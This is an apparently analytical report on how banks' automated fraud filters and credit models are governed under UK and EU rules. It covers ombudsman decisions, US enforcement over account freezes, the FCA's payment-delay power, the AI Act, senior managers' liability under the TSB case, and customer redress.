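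Customers seldom win compensation for the block itself, because the ombudsman asks whether the bank acted fairly, and a bank can act fairly in blocking a genuine payment. In August 2024 Santander's system stopped a customer, Ms W, from sending money to someone who was going to invest it for her. She was abroad and reluctant to answer all the bank's questions. Santander suspended her online and mobile banking for about six weeks, then let the payment go ahead after warning her about investment fraud. In *DRN-5746005*, the Financial Ombudsman Service treated the block as justified because the payment resembled a well-known scam. But it found that Santander's delays and poor communication had "seriously let down" Ms W, and that the £400 the bank had already paid her was fair compensation.

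Other decisions follow the same pattern. Davy's *DRN-5595141*, an ombudsman's decision about a Halifax card that stopped working while the customer was on holiday, found no error because the bank had followed its terms and procedures. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5568686*, Halifax paid another customer £125 after admitting that it should not have blocked his online banking. He had spent six hours trying to make a payment, but the ombudsman did not consider most of that time the bank's fault. Scoop's *Fraud Check Delays Well Worth The Inconvenience, Says Banking Ombudsman* reports that a New Zealand customer whose bank refused to send $500,000 for a gold purchase lost his complaint about the delay but accepted $1,500 for how the bank had explained it.

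This approach is reasonable for individual complaints, because a bank that had to pay for every false positive would let more fraud through. But it also lets a bank stop five times as many honest payments as it needs to and lose hardly any complaints, as long as its staff are polite and prompt. The head of payments and the regulator have to look at the total number of honest payments stopped, because the ombudsman does not.

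They should also look at who gets blocked, because the overall rate of 0.1% doesn't show whether some customers are blocked more often than others. Suppose customers who regularly send money to relatives abroad make 5% of the bank's payments, and the model wrongly flags 0.3% of them. These customers would then have about 1,500 of the 9,999 wrongful blocks, or 15%. Their good payments would be more than three times as likely to be stopped as other customers'. The same people would also be blocked repeatedly, since next month's payment will look much like this month's.

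### When a filter freezes the whole account

Two American cases show how much more harm a bank does by freezing an account than by stopping a payment. During the pandemic, 12 states paid unemployment benefits on prepaid cards run by Bank of America. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2022) with the bank describes what happened when cardholders reported that someone had stolen their money. The bank settled without admitting or denying the findings.

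The bank at first investigated these reports, for example by checking footage from cash machines. As reports surged in 2020, it replaced this with an automated filter that checked for three warning signs. If a report matched any of them, the bank rejected the claim and froze the account. The bank acknowledged in an internal presentation that identifying fraud would require a detailed review of accounts, which "given the volume, is unmanageable". It rejected about 188,000 claims this way. People lost access to their benefits for weeks or months, and some faced eviction or had their cars repossessed.

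Appealing was nearly impossible. Californians generally had to prove their identity again through a state agency that, in August 2020, was resolving 1% of the calls it received. Until March 2021, the only exception was for people whose hardship complaint reached the bank's executives through a politician, a lawyer or the media. The order bars the bank from freezing these accounts solely because of an automated filter's result. Two regulators fined the bank a total of $225 million, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million*.

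The bank was right that it could not review everything in detail, but a bank that cannot check its suspicions should choose a response that does less harm when they are wrong. From March 2021, Bank of America let cardholders prove their identity to the bank directly and then restored their cards, which it could have done from the start.

Employee involvement did not prevent harm at Wells Fargo. From at least 2011 to 2016, the bank typically froze all of a customer's accounts when it suspected that a single deposit was fraudulent. More than a million customers lost access to their money, for at least two weeks on average. The bank was paying them over $160 million, or roughly $160 each. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau blamed a "faulty automated filter" in its press release, *CFPB Orders Wells Fargo to Pay $3.7 Billion for Widespread Mismanagement*, but its *Consent Order* (2022) describes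 a system that picked out suspect accounts for employees to review. The main fault seems to have been the bank's policy of freezing everything. The order requires the bank to hold only the suspect deposit, or use another limited restriction, when that is reasonable and enough to prevent further fraud.

### The UK power to delay a payment

UK banks can delay a suspicious transfer instead of immediately sending or refusing it. Since 30 October 2024, they have been able to delay one until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) explains the conditions.

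The bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the customer, and must establish them by the end of the next business day. It may use the delay only to contact the customer or others who can help it decide, such as the police or the recipient's bank, and must release the payment as soon as it is satisfied. If a customer orders a transfer on a Monday, the bank has until the end of Tuesday to establish its grounds and tell the customer, and until the end of Friday to send or refuse the payment. The power covers sterling transfers within the UK, but not ordinary card purchases, which the shop initiates.

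An alert from a model may not be enough to justify a delay. The FCA expects an "objective factual foundation", and warns that an unusual payment is only a reason to ask more questions, because honest customers do unusual things. Banks may take their fraud technology into account, and the FCA sets no minimum probability. But if only 7% of a bank's alerts are right, the bank is in a much stronger position if a person looks for other evidence, such as a report about the recipient's account. Only 0.25% of the extra alerts under the stricter threshold are right, so the score alone would be very weak grounds for delaying those payments.

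The bank must pay any interest or charges that the delay causes, including a late fee from another company. It does not have to cover wider losses, such as a missed investment gain. Under the guidance, banks should also record the grounds for each delay, how long it lasted, the amount, whether the payment went through, and whether the customer was vulnerable. These records would let the head of payments work out how many delayed payments were genuine.

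Even if the four-day limit had been in force, it would not have prevented Ms W's six weeks without online banking, because it applies to the payment and not to restrictions on the account. A separate rule requires banks to lift a security block on a card or online banking as soon as practicable once the reason for it has gone, but sets no number of days. The head of payments should set his own deadline, after which someone senior has to approve any further restriction.

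### Where people help

Branch staff can stop a fraud by talking to the customer. In April 2025 two customers went into a bank branch to withdraw money for a roofing company. They had already paid £16,000 for work on their gutters, and the company now wanted another £15,000. The roofers had followed them and were waiting outside in a van. A member of staff called the police, who arrested two people on suspicion of fraud. UK Finance describes the case as an example of the Banking Protocol, under which branch staff alert the police to suspected scams. In 2025 the scheme prevented £58.8 million of losses through about 12,000 emergency calls, or almost £4,900 a call.

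Conversations like this are becoming more important as the types of fraud change. Losses to investment, purchase, romance and advance-fee scams rose by 35% in 2025. In these scams, the victim trusts the recipient and may ignore every on-screen warning. The first payments are often small, so a model does not flag them as unusual. Someone who asks how the customer met the adviser may learn more, though a customer who trusts the criminal may lie to the bank.

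The bank could make better use of the 72 people it would need to review every flag. Suppose it holds 600 large transfers a day and spends 20 minutes on each, including a call to the customer. That takes 200 hours. Most customers with a blocked payment can clear it in the app, but suppose 500 a day need to speak to someone for ten minutes, which takes 83 hours. Spending five minutes checking each of 300 randomly chosen decisions takes another 25 hours. The total is 308 hours, or about 41 people.

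Customers who have lost money to fraud before should also reach a person quickly, since criminals often target them again. UK police sent payment firms 741 notices in 2025 about customers who were vulnerable to fraud. A bank can use such a notice to route the customer's unusual transfers to trained staff. It should tell the customer where possible and end the arrangement when it is no longer needed. Otherwise, it will have created another group whose transfers are blocked more often.

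Before a new threshold takes effect, someone should also test it on last week's payments to see which customers it would newly block. If many of them are paying rent or are abroad, the head of payments may decide to send them a challenge instead.

### EU rules on instant payments and monitoring

A euro-area bank with doubts about an instant transfer must send the money or reject the order within ten seconds, so it cannot hold the transfer for an analyst to review. This makes the threshold even more important than in the UK. To save time, the Instant Payments Regulation requires banks to screen their customers against EU sanctions lists at least once a day, instead of during each instant transfer. Banks must also compare the recipient's name with the account number before the customer confirms, which helps against criminals who pose as someone else. The check does little against investment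 scams, because the name the victim enters matches the account.

EU payment firms already have to monitor transactions for fraud. A new Payment Services Regulation will strengthen this duty and include real-time monitoring of instant transfers, according to Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. Negotiators reached a political agreement in November 2025. The software vendor Finologee expected official publication in the second half of 2026, with most of the rules applying about 21 months later. Banks would then have to comply starting between spring and autumn 2028.

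The agreed text also makes payment firms liable for some customers' losses if the firms' fraud prevention is inadequate. This should push careless firms to improve, but it gives every firm another reason to block legitimate payments. Regulators who check only whether a bank missed too many frauds would make that problem worse.

### The AI Act's exception for fraud detection

The EU's AI Act exempts fraud detection from the strict duties it places on credit scoring. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published in May, would apply this exemption when fraud detection is the system's main purpose. A tool that spots forged payslips in loan applications would qualify, even if the lender also used its output to assess credit. But a lender could not avoid the duties by adding a fraud check to a credit-scoring system.

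The fraud exception matters less for payments than it seems to, because a system that estimates whether a payment is fraudulent does not assess whether the customer can repay a debt, so it would fall outside the credit category anyway. Likewise, the draft excludes systems for detecting money laundering from the exception, but they are still not high-risk unless they also help to assess creditworthiness. But William Fry's *High risk AI in financial services* notes that there is no matching exception for systems that assess risk or set prices in life and health insurance, unless the fraud detection is properly a separate system.

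The European Commission counts bank accounts and payment services among the essential services that a credit assessment can control access to. It is therefore odd that the duties cover a model that refuses a small loan but not a fraud system that cuts someone off from their only account. Fraud systems have to change quickly as criminals adapt, which is a reason to exempt them, but that reason is much stronger for stopping a single payment than for freezing an account. A bank would do well to apply the Act's oversight standards to freezes voluntarily.

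### Is a block a "significant" decision?

In the UK and the EU, the general right to a human reviewer covers only decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. The law does not list payment blocks among these. The preamble to the EU's data protection regulation mentions fraud monitoring as a purpose for which governments may authorise automated decisions, so the drafters probably thought some fraud-monitoring decisions would be significant.

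Under guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, whether a decision has a significant effect depends on how much it affects someone's circumstances and choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it excludes them from something. A refused card payment that the customer clears in two minutes is unlikely to count as significant. Six weeks without online banking probably does, and a blocked deposit that causes someone to lose a house purchase might. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had made automated decisions with significant effects when it deactivated several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Those drivers lost their income, so the case is closer to a frozen account than to a failed payment.

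A bank cannot tell in advance which blocks will be significant, because the same refusal may be a nuisance to one customer and a disaster to another. It would be safer to offer contact with a person to anyone who has not cleared a block within, say, an hour, and to have a person approve any restriction on a whole account that lasts more than a day. In the worked example, the 500 daily calls already cover most of the customers who have not cleared a block within an hour.

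Banks have a good reason not to explain in detail why they blocked a payment, since the details would help criminals. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5752332*, a Tesco Bank customer complained about a card blocked abroad, and the ombudsman would not tell him what had triggered the block. When a bank delays a transfer, the FCA expects it to give its grounds for suspicion unless the law forbids it. Banks could do the same for most card blocks by telling the customer that a payment was unusually large or came from a new device, without revealing the score or the threshold.

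## Showing reasonable steps, and what happens after a failure

A head of payments can choose a sensible threshold for his bank's fraud filter and still see it fail. The FCA or PRA can punish him personally only if he did not take reasonable steps to prevent the failure. Either way, the bank has to put things right for its customers.

### The four things a regulator must prove

Under the "duty of responsibility" in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a regulator that wants to punish a senior manager has to prove that:

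1. the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
2. it did so in an activity that the manager was responsible for managing;
3. the manager held that role while the breach was happening; and
4. the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

Harm to customers does not by itself meet the first condition. If a loan model wrongly refuses 120 people, the FCA must still identify a rule the bank broke, such as a requirement to have adequate controls. A bank with good controls can have a faulty model for a short time without breaking any rule, and then nobody is liable under this duty.

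The manager's statement of responsibilities is the natural starting point for the second condition, but what she ran in practice also matters. A head of lending who approved every change to a model would struggle to argue that the model was the technology department's responsibility.

The third condition makes dates important. Suppose a fault begins on 1 March, a new head of lending takes over on 15 March and the bank fixes the fault on 30 April. Her predecessor may have to answer for letting it start, and she may have to answer for letting it continue. Her defence is good for her first few days in the job but weaker by the middle of April.

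Most arguments will be about the fourth condition. The comparison is with a reasonable person in the same job with the same information, not with an investigator who knows the outcome. Addleshaw Goddard points to the FCA's guidance on "personal culpability" under its conduct rules, where the test is whether the person acted deliberately or fell below a reasonable standard. The law firm expects this to be highly controversial when it is the AI tool that has behaved unreasonably.

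Parliament legislated in 2013 to make bank managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but reversed this in 2016, so the regulator must now prove that they had not. A manager without records is still at a disadvantage, because investigators will have the bank's emails and minutes while she relies on her memory of a meeting several years ago.

The regulators can also use their conduct rules for senior managers, which a careless manager can break even if her firm happens not to break any rules.

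### Outcomes in public, care in law

In October 2025 David Geale, the FCA's executive director of payments and digital finance, told MPs that "somebody is on the hook" under the Senior Managers Regime and that "the buck stops with an individual" (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). Under the law, an algorithm can do serious harm without anyone being punished, though a customer who heard Geale might expect otherwise.

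Suppose two banks buy the same model, which has a fault that good testing would find nine times out of ten. The head of lending at the first bank has the model tested, but the tests happen to miss the fault. The head of lending at the second bank has no testing done. Customers of both banks suffer equally, but only the second manager has been careless. She would have been just as careless if the fault had never caused any harm, though the FCA would probably never have heard about it.

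It is right to punish carelessness rather than bad results. If managers were penalized for bad luck, they would avoid even models that make fewer mistakes than staff, because a model's mistakes are easier to trace to a single approval. Regulators could describe the position more accurately, though, by saying that an accountable person must always explain a bad outcome and see that the bank corrects it, but faces a penalty only if she took too little care.

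Geale also told the MPs that "I did not understand it" is not a defence, and that managers should understand what they are deploying or what they are trying to achieve. A head of lending who cannot follow the workings of a machine-learning model can more realistically be expected to understand the aim. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said at the same hearing that higher risks require more understanding. He accepted that nobody can fully understand such models, and suggested limits, tests for surprising behaviour and kill switches to manage the remaining unknowns.

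### The records worth keeping

Geale said FCA supervisors look at what a firm designed a product to do, what customers got and what controls the firm had, not at the code of individual models. An evidence file for an algorithm should let an outsider see the same three things.

| Record | Why it counts |
|---|---|
| Approvals, with reasons and conditions | The manager weighed the risks before launch, using what she knew then |
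| Questions she asked, and the answers | She tested what people told her |
| Monitoring reports, with the action taken | She noticed problems and responded, or had a reason to wait |
| Refusals to approve a launch or a change | Her approval was not automatic |
| Requests for staff, money or data, and the replies | She sought the means to do the job, and someone else may have denied them |
| Handover notes | She knew about certain problems when she arrived, and passed others on when she left |

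Refusals are easy to leave out of the record because no change follows that would need documenting. If a head of lending has approved all 40 changes her staff proposed, the FCA may wonder whether she read them. A record that she refused one change because the supplier had not tested the model on self-employed applicants would be better evidence of care than 40 signatures.

Monitoring reports can also count against her. An unopened report of a sharp rise in refusals is proof that the bank had the information and she did not use it. Having no report would be no safer, since the FCA would then ask why the bank had measured nothing. A one-page weekly report that she has time to read, with a line underneath recording her decision, would protect her better.

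Handover notes should list the known faults, the conditions attached to each approval and any validators' concerns the bank has not yet dealt with. The new manager should then record what she checked in her first weeks, because whether she is liable for a fault may depend on when she could have discovered it.

Notes made at the time are much more persuasive than a reconstruction, because even an honest manager who writes down her reasons after a failure will find it hard to ignore the outcome. Simmons & Simmons reports that some firms are revisiting their "Reasonable Steps frameworks", the procedures by which managers show that they have met the test, partly because the regime has been in force for so long.

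### Two files for the same fault

Suppose a supplier's update causes a credit model to read some people's weekly pay as their monthly pay. Two banks use the model. Each normally refuses 800 of its 4,000 weekly applications, and now refuses 860. Both banks suspend automated refusals after two weeks, by which time each has wrongly refused 120 people. The files of their heads of lending look like this:

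| Stage | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | Validators run 2,000 old applications through both versions and find no unexplained changes. She asks what they could not test, then approves the update on condition that analysts check refusals over each fortnight as well as each week. | She replies "Fine by me" to an email with the supplier's release notes attached. |
| First week | The refusal rate is 21.5%, just below the alarm level. She initials the report and asks to see the next one early. | The report goes to her inbox. There is no reply. |
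| Second week | The fortnightly check raises an alarm. She suspends automated refusals the same day. | A journalist asks about a refused customer. The operations team finds the fault and suspends refusals. |
| Afterwards | Staff reassess everyone refused since the update. She asks which other models use the same pay data. | The supplier corrects the fault. Nobody looks for the people refused until the FCA asks. |

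The fortnightly check worked because chance variation matters less in a larger sample. The rise was about 2.4 standard errors above normal over one week, but 3.4 over two.

The manager at Bank A could still be criticised. The validators' test might have missed the fault because the bank had converted all pay in its old records to monthly figures, which, with hindsight, somebody should have thought of. But she used independent testers, asked about the limits of their work and added a safeguard, so the FCA would have difficulty proving that a reasonable head of lending would have done more. The manager at Bank B might argue, perhaps correctly, that testing would have missed the fault anyway, but she has no evidence that she considered the risk, and she ignored the first report.

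Bank A's file could fit on two pages and still be better than a cabinet full of standard forms at Bank B. A useful sign that a record is genuine is that something changed because of it, as the monitoring did when the manager at Bank A attached her condition.

### TSB and the supplier's letter

In April 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB Bank, for relying too heavily on a supplier's assurances. The case concerned a move to a new computer system, not automated decision-making, but a manager who buys a credit model could easily make the same mistake.

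Over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018, TSB moved from the systems of its former owner, Lloyds, to a platform built by SABIS, the IT companies of its new Spanish parent, Sabadell. The data transferred successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, as did branch technology. The problems affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not return to normal until December.

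Abarca was accountable for the migration and for TSB's relationship with SABIS, whose Spanish company he had run before joining TSB. On 5 April SABIS said in a letter that it was confident the platform would be ready, although some tests were unfinished. It added that three of its four critical subcontractors had confirmed they were ready. The PRA's final notice describes these assurances as partly "forward looking statements of good intention". All but one came with caveats about outstanding tasks or tests.

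Abarca did not ask for an updated letter. On 17 April he told the board in a single paragraph that SABIS was prepared, adding, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board's papers did not include the letter, so the directors could not read its caveats. TSB decided the next day to go ahead.

The PRA also criticised him for not having SABIS formally reassessed after problems with several smaller launches in the preceding months. It held that he could not simply rely on the subcontractors' contracts complying with its outsourcing rules. It acknowledged that he had been instrumental in postponing the migration from November 2017, and it did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. It nevertheless concluded that his conduct fell "outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his position.

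The fine began at 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, or £116,600. A 30% discount for settling reduced it to £81,620.

Suppliers of credit models write letters containing forecasts such as "We are confident that the model will perform well for your customers." A head of lending needs to know which tests the supplier has finished, on what kind of borrowers, and what went wrong in them. If she then recommends the model to the board, she should attach the supplier's answers, including those that count against the model.

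The case is a limited guide. Abarca settled, so no tribunal tested the PRA's reasoning. The case also concerned a migration, where a manager must gather evidence before the launch date. A model can deteriorate gradually, which makes it harder to say when a reasonable person would have acted.

### The guidance MPs asked for

The Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published on 20 January 2026, addressed this uncertainty. According to Addleshaw Goddard's summary, the MPs concluded that the FCA and PRA were not doing enough to manage the risks of AI. They wanted the FCA to explain how consumer protection rules apply to AI and to give guidance on the assurance expected of senior managers. Assurance here means confidence backed by evidence. A head of lending might want to know whether a supplier's own test report is enough or whether she must pay for an independent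 one.

The Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA all rejected the criticism that they were taking a "wait and see" approach to AI, according to FIN's *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026). Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the FCA pointed to its 2024 statement on how existing rules apply to AI, and that the Bank pointed to its model risk principles, which it planned to build on during 2026.

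In May the FCA invited views on what good practice looks like. Ropes & Gray (2026) advised that, in the meantime, firms should be able to show how their AI governance works in practice. In June Henrike Mueller, who manages the FCA's AI strategy team, said the forthcoming paper needed to "answer the most urgent questions", FOW reported.

The paper appeared on 19 October. The FCA took its examples of good and poor practice from its supervision, discussions with the industry and AI testing programmes. The examples cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to the Latham & Watkins summary on LawFuel. Firms had found it hard to see how the existing rules apply to new and untested uses of AI, according to the same summary.

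Reactions to the FCA paper differed. Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass* quoted the consultancy Broadstone making the point in the headline. The lawyer David Rundle complained in Investment Week that the paper clarified little.

Rundle's complaint is fair from the point of view of a manager, who needs to know where the legal minimum lies between the examples of good and poor practice. Some of the examples come from firms that volunteered for the FCA's testing programmes. Those firms are probably more careful than most, so their good practice may be well above what the law requires.

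A fixed minimum, such as a rule that banks must test 3,000 cases, would be too lax for some mortgage models and excessive for a chatbot that gives out branch opening hours, and many firms would test no more than the minimum. The FCA could instead publish short invented cases and say whether the manager in each had taken reasonable steps. The PRA's guidance on individual accountability already contains hypothetical scenarios in which executives might be accountable, and one of them, a failure to monitor an outsourced service, closely resembles what later happened at TSB. Addleshaw Goddard's example of an AI tool that fails 5% of customers would be a good first case for the FCA.

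### Who has faced a penalty

As of early December 2026, no UK regulator appears to have publicly sanctioned a senior manager over an algorithm. Geale told the Treasury Committee in October 2025 that he knew of no intervention specific to AI. He mentioned earlier enforcement over an algorithm in high-cost, short-term lending, but that action was against a firm, which had not adequately understood what its "black box" was doing. The fines over Citigroup's $444 billion order were also against the firm.

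Recent cases against senior individuals have mostly involved more familiar kinds of misconduct. CMS's *Upper Tribunal Decision/FCA* (2025) covers two former Metro Bank executives who knew of a material error in the data behind the bank's capital figures when the bank published them without qualification. Jones's *FCA bans and fines for 'reckless adviser' and fund manager upheld* (2026) describes two men who recklessly exposed pension savers to unsuitable investments. Mondaq's *FCA decides to fine Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor £99,600 for disclosure failings* reports that Fuenmayor has taken his case to the Upper Tribunal, so the findings are provisional.

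| Individual | Subject of the case | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Carlos Abarca, TSB | Oversight of an IT supplier | £81,620 |
| Craig Donaldson, Metro Bank | Misleading capital figures | £167,325 |
| David Arden, Metro Bank | Misleading capital figures | £100,950 |
| Stephen Burdett, Synergy Wealth | Unsuitable pension investments | £265,071 and a ban |
| James Goodchild, Westbury Private Clients | Unsuitable pension investments | £47,600 and a ban |
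| Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor | Failure to disclose information to the FCA | £99,600, not final |

Abarca's case is the only one in the table, which is not a complete list, that depended on how well a manager had supervised technology. It is usually easier to prove that someone knew about a problem than that a reasonable person would have found it. The Metro Bank case should still worry anyone in charge of a model, because a head of lending who knows that her refusal figures are wrong and lets the bank publish them anyway could not blame the algorithm.

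The lack of cases involving algorithms might mean that firms have been careful, that regulators have dealt with problems privately, or that such cases are hard to prove. Enforcement is also slow. Five years passed between TSB's failure and Abarca's fine, so a penalty for a failure in 2025 might not appear until 2030.

### Whether the threat changes behaviour

Fines of this size are a weak deterrent on their own. Suppose a manager would gain a £20,000 bonus by skipping a model's tests but would risk a £40,000 fine. If she cared only about the money, the fine would deter her only if she thought the chance of getting it was above 50%. But if a public finding against her would also cost her £1 million in future earnings, a chance of about 2% would be enough. Most of the regime's deterrent effect therefore has to come from the threat to managers' careers and from their knowing that someone may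 ask them to explain themselves.

There is little evidence that managers respond to this. When the PRA reviewed the regime in 2020, most of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved behaviour, but they were describing their own conduct to their own regulator, so the result is somewhat suspect. Geale attributed firms' cautious use of AI to the regime. Tom Mutton, a director at the Bank of England, told the same committee that firms are cautious because they know a flawed system could damage their reputation and profits. Both explanations may be right, and nobody seems to have separated the two effects.

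Researchers could compare complaints or control failures before and after the regime began for banks in 2016, insurers in 2018 and most other financial firms in 2019. This might reveal an effect, though other rules also changed in those years. Researchers would still learn little about algorithms, because few firms had them in their present form at the time.

Caution can also harm customers. Addleshaw Goddard understands that MPs heard evidence that unclear personal liability may be discouraging some uses of AI. Delaying a bad model is good, but Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, told the committee that the regulator had seen many cases in which AI credit decisions gave customers better outcomes. A manager who turns down such a model harms the people her underwriters will wrongly refuse, and no regulator is likely to investigate her for it. Her file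 should therefore compare the model's errors with those of the existing process, so that she also has to justify keeping that process.

Complaints about paperwork are easier to answer, because a firm can drop any record that nobody would use to make or check a decision. The government's 2026 reforms aim to remove some of the remaining paperwork.

The TSB case gives some support to the worry about scapegoats. The board had ultimate oversight of the migration and another senior manager shared the outsourcing duties, yet Abarca appears to be the only individual the regulators publicly punished. However, he had the authority to demand better evidence from SABIS and enough warning to know that he should. A manager would have a much stronger claim to be a scapegoat if her parent company had imposed the supplier and refused her requests for test results, and she had kept records of the refusals.

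### Telling the regulator

After a failure, a senior manager has a further personal duty to tell the regulators anything they would reasonably expect to be told. Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor* sets out two of the factors the FCA considers: whether the person could reasonably have assumed that the information was significant to the regulator, and whether any decision not to report followed reasonable enquiry. Some new guidance on this duty took effect on 1 September 2026, under the timetable in the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026).

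A head of lending who has just discovered 120 wrongful refusals should report them without waiting for a full explanation if the fault looks serious. She should also be careful about what she claims. Stephenson Harwood warns that recklessness about the truth of a statement to the FCA can amount to a lack of integrity, even without dishonesty. She can safely say that the firm has found 120 cases and is still checking, if that is true, but it would be dangerous to say that no other customers were affected if nobody has looked.

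### What customers get

A fine on a manager goes to the Treasury, not to the people the firm harmed. TSB itself paid its customers £32.7 million in redress, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority, about 400 times the fine Abarca paid.

Customers first need the bank to correct the result, and Geale told MPs that he would expect a firm to do this before dealing with the cause. In the example of the misread pay, the bank should use the correct incomes to rerun all 1,720 refusals from the two weeks, because most of the 120 people it wrongly refused will not have complained. It should offer those 120 people the loans they should have had, and ask the credit reference agencies to remove any trace of the failed applications that could count against them elsewhere.

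Applicants refused because of an error also need an explanation they can use. From "We recorded your weekly pay as your monthly pay", an applicant can learn that the refusal had nothing to do with their record as a borrower. If the letter says only "A technical issue affected some applications", they may be afraid to apply again. The accountable person should approve the wording, though she need not write each letter, because she knows what went wrong and the staff who answer complaints may not.

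Some applicants will have lost money. Suppose one of them wanted £5,000 over three years at 10% interest, and after the refusal borrowed it from another lender at 20%. With equal monthly payments, the second loan costs about £880 more. Offering a new loan today would not repay the extra interest the applicant has already paid, so the bank should cover that and any charge for leaving the other loan early. It may also owe compensation for distress, for example if the applicant missed a rent payment while looking for another lender.

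A bank normally has eight weeks to answer a complaint, after which the customer can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service free of charge. The ombudsman does not have to find any individual at fault, so it can order compensation even if the head of lending took every step the FCA could reasonably expect of her.
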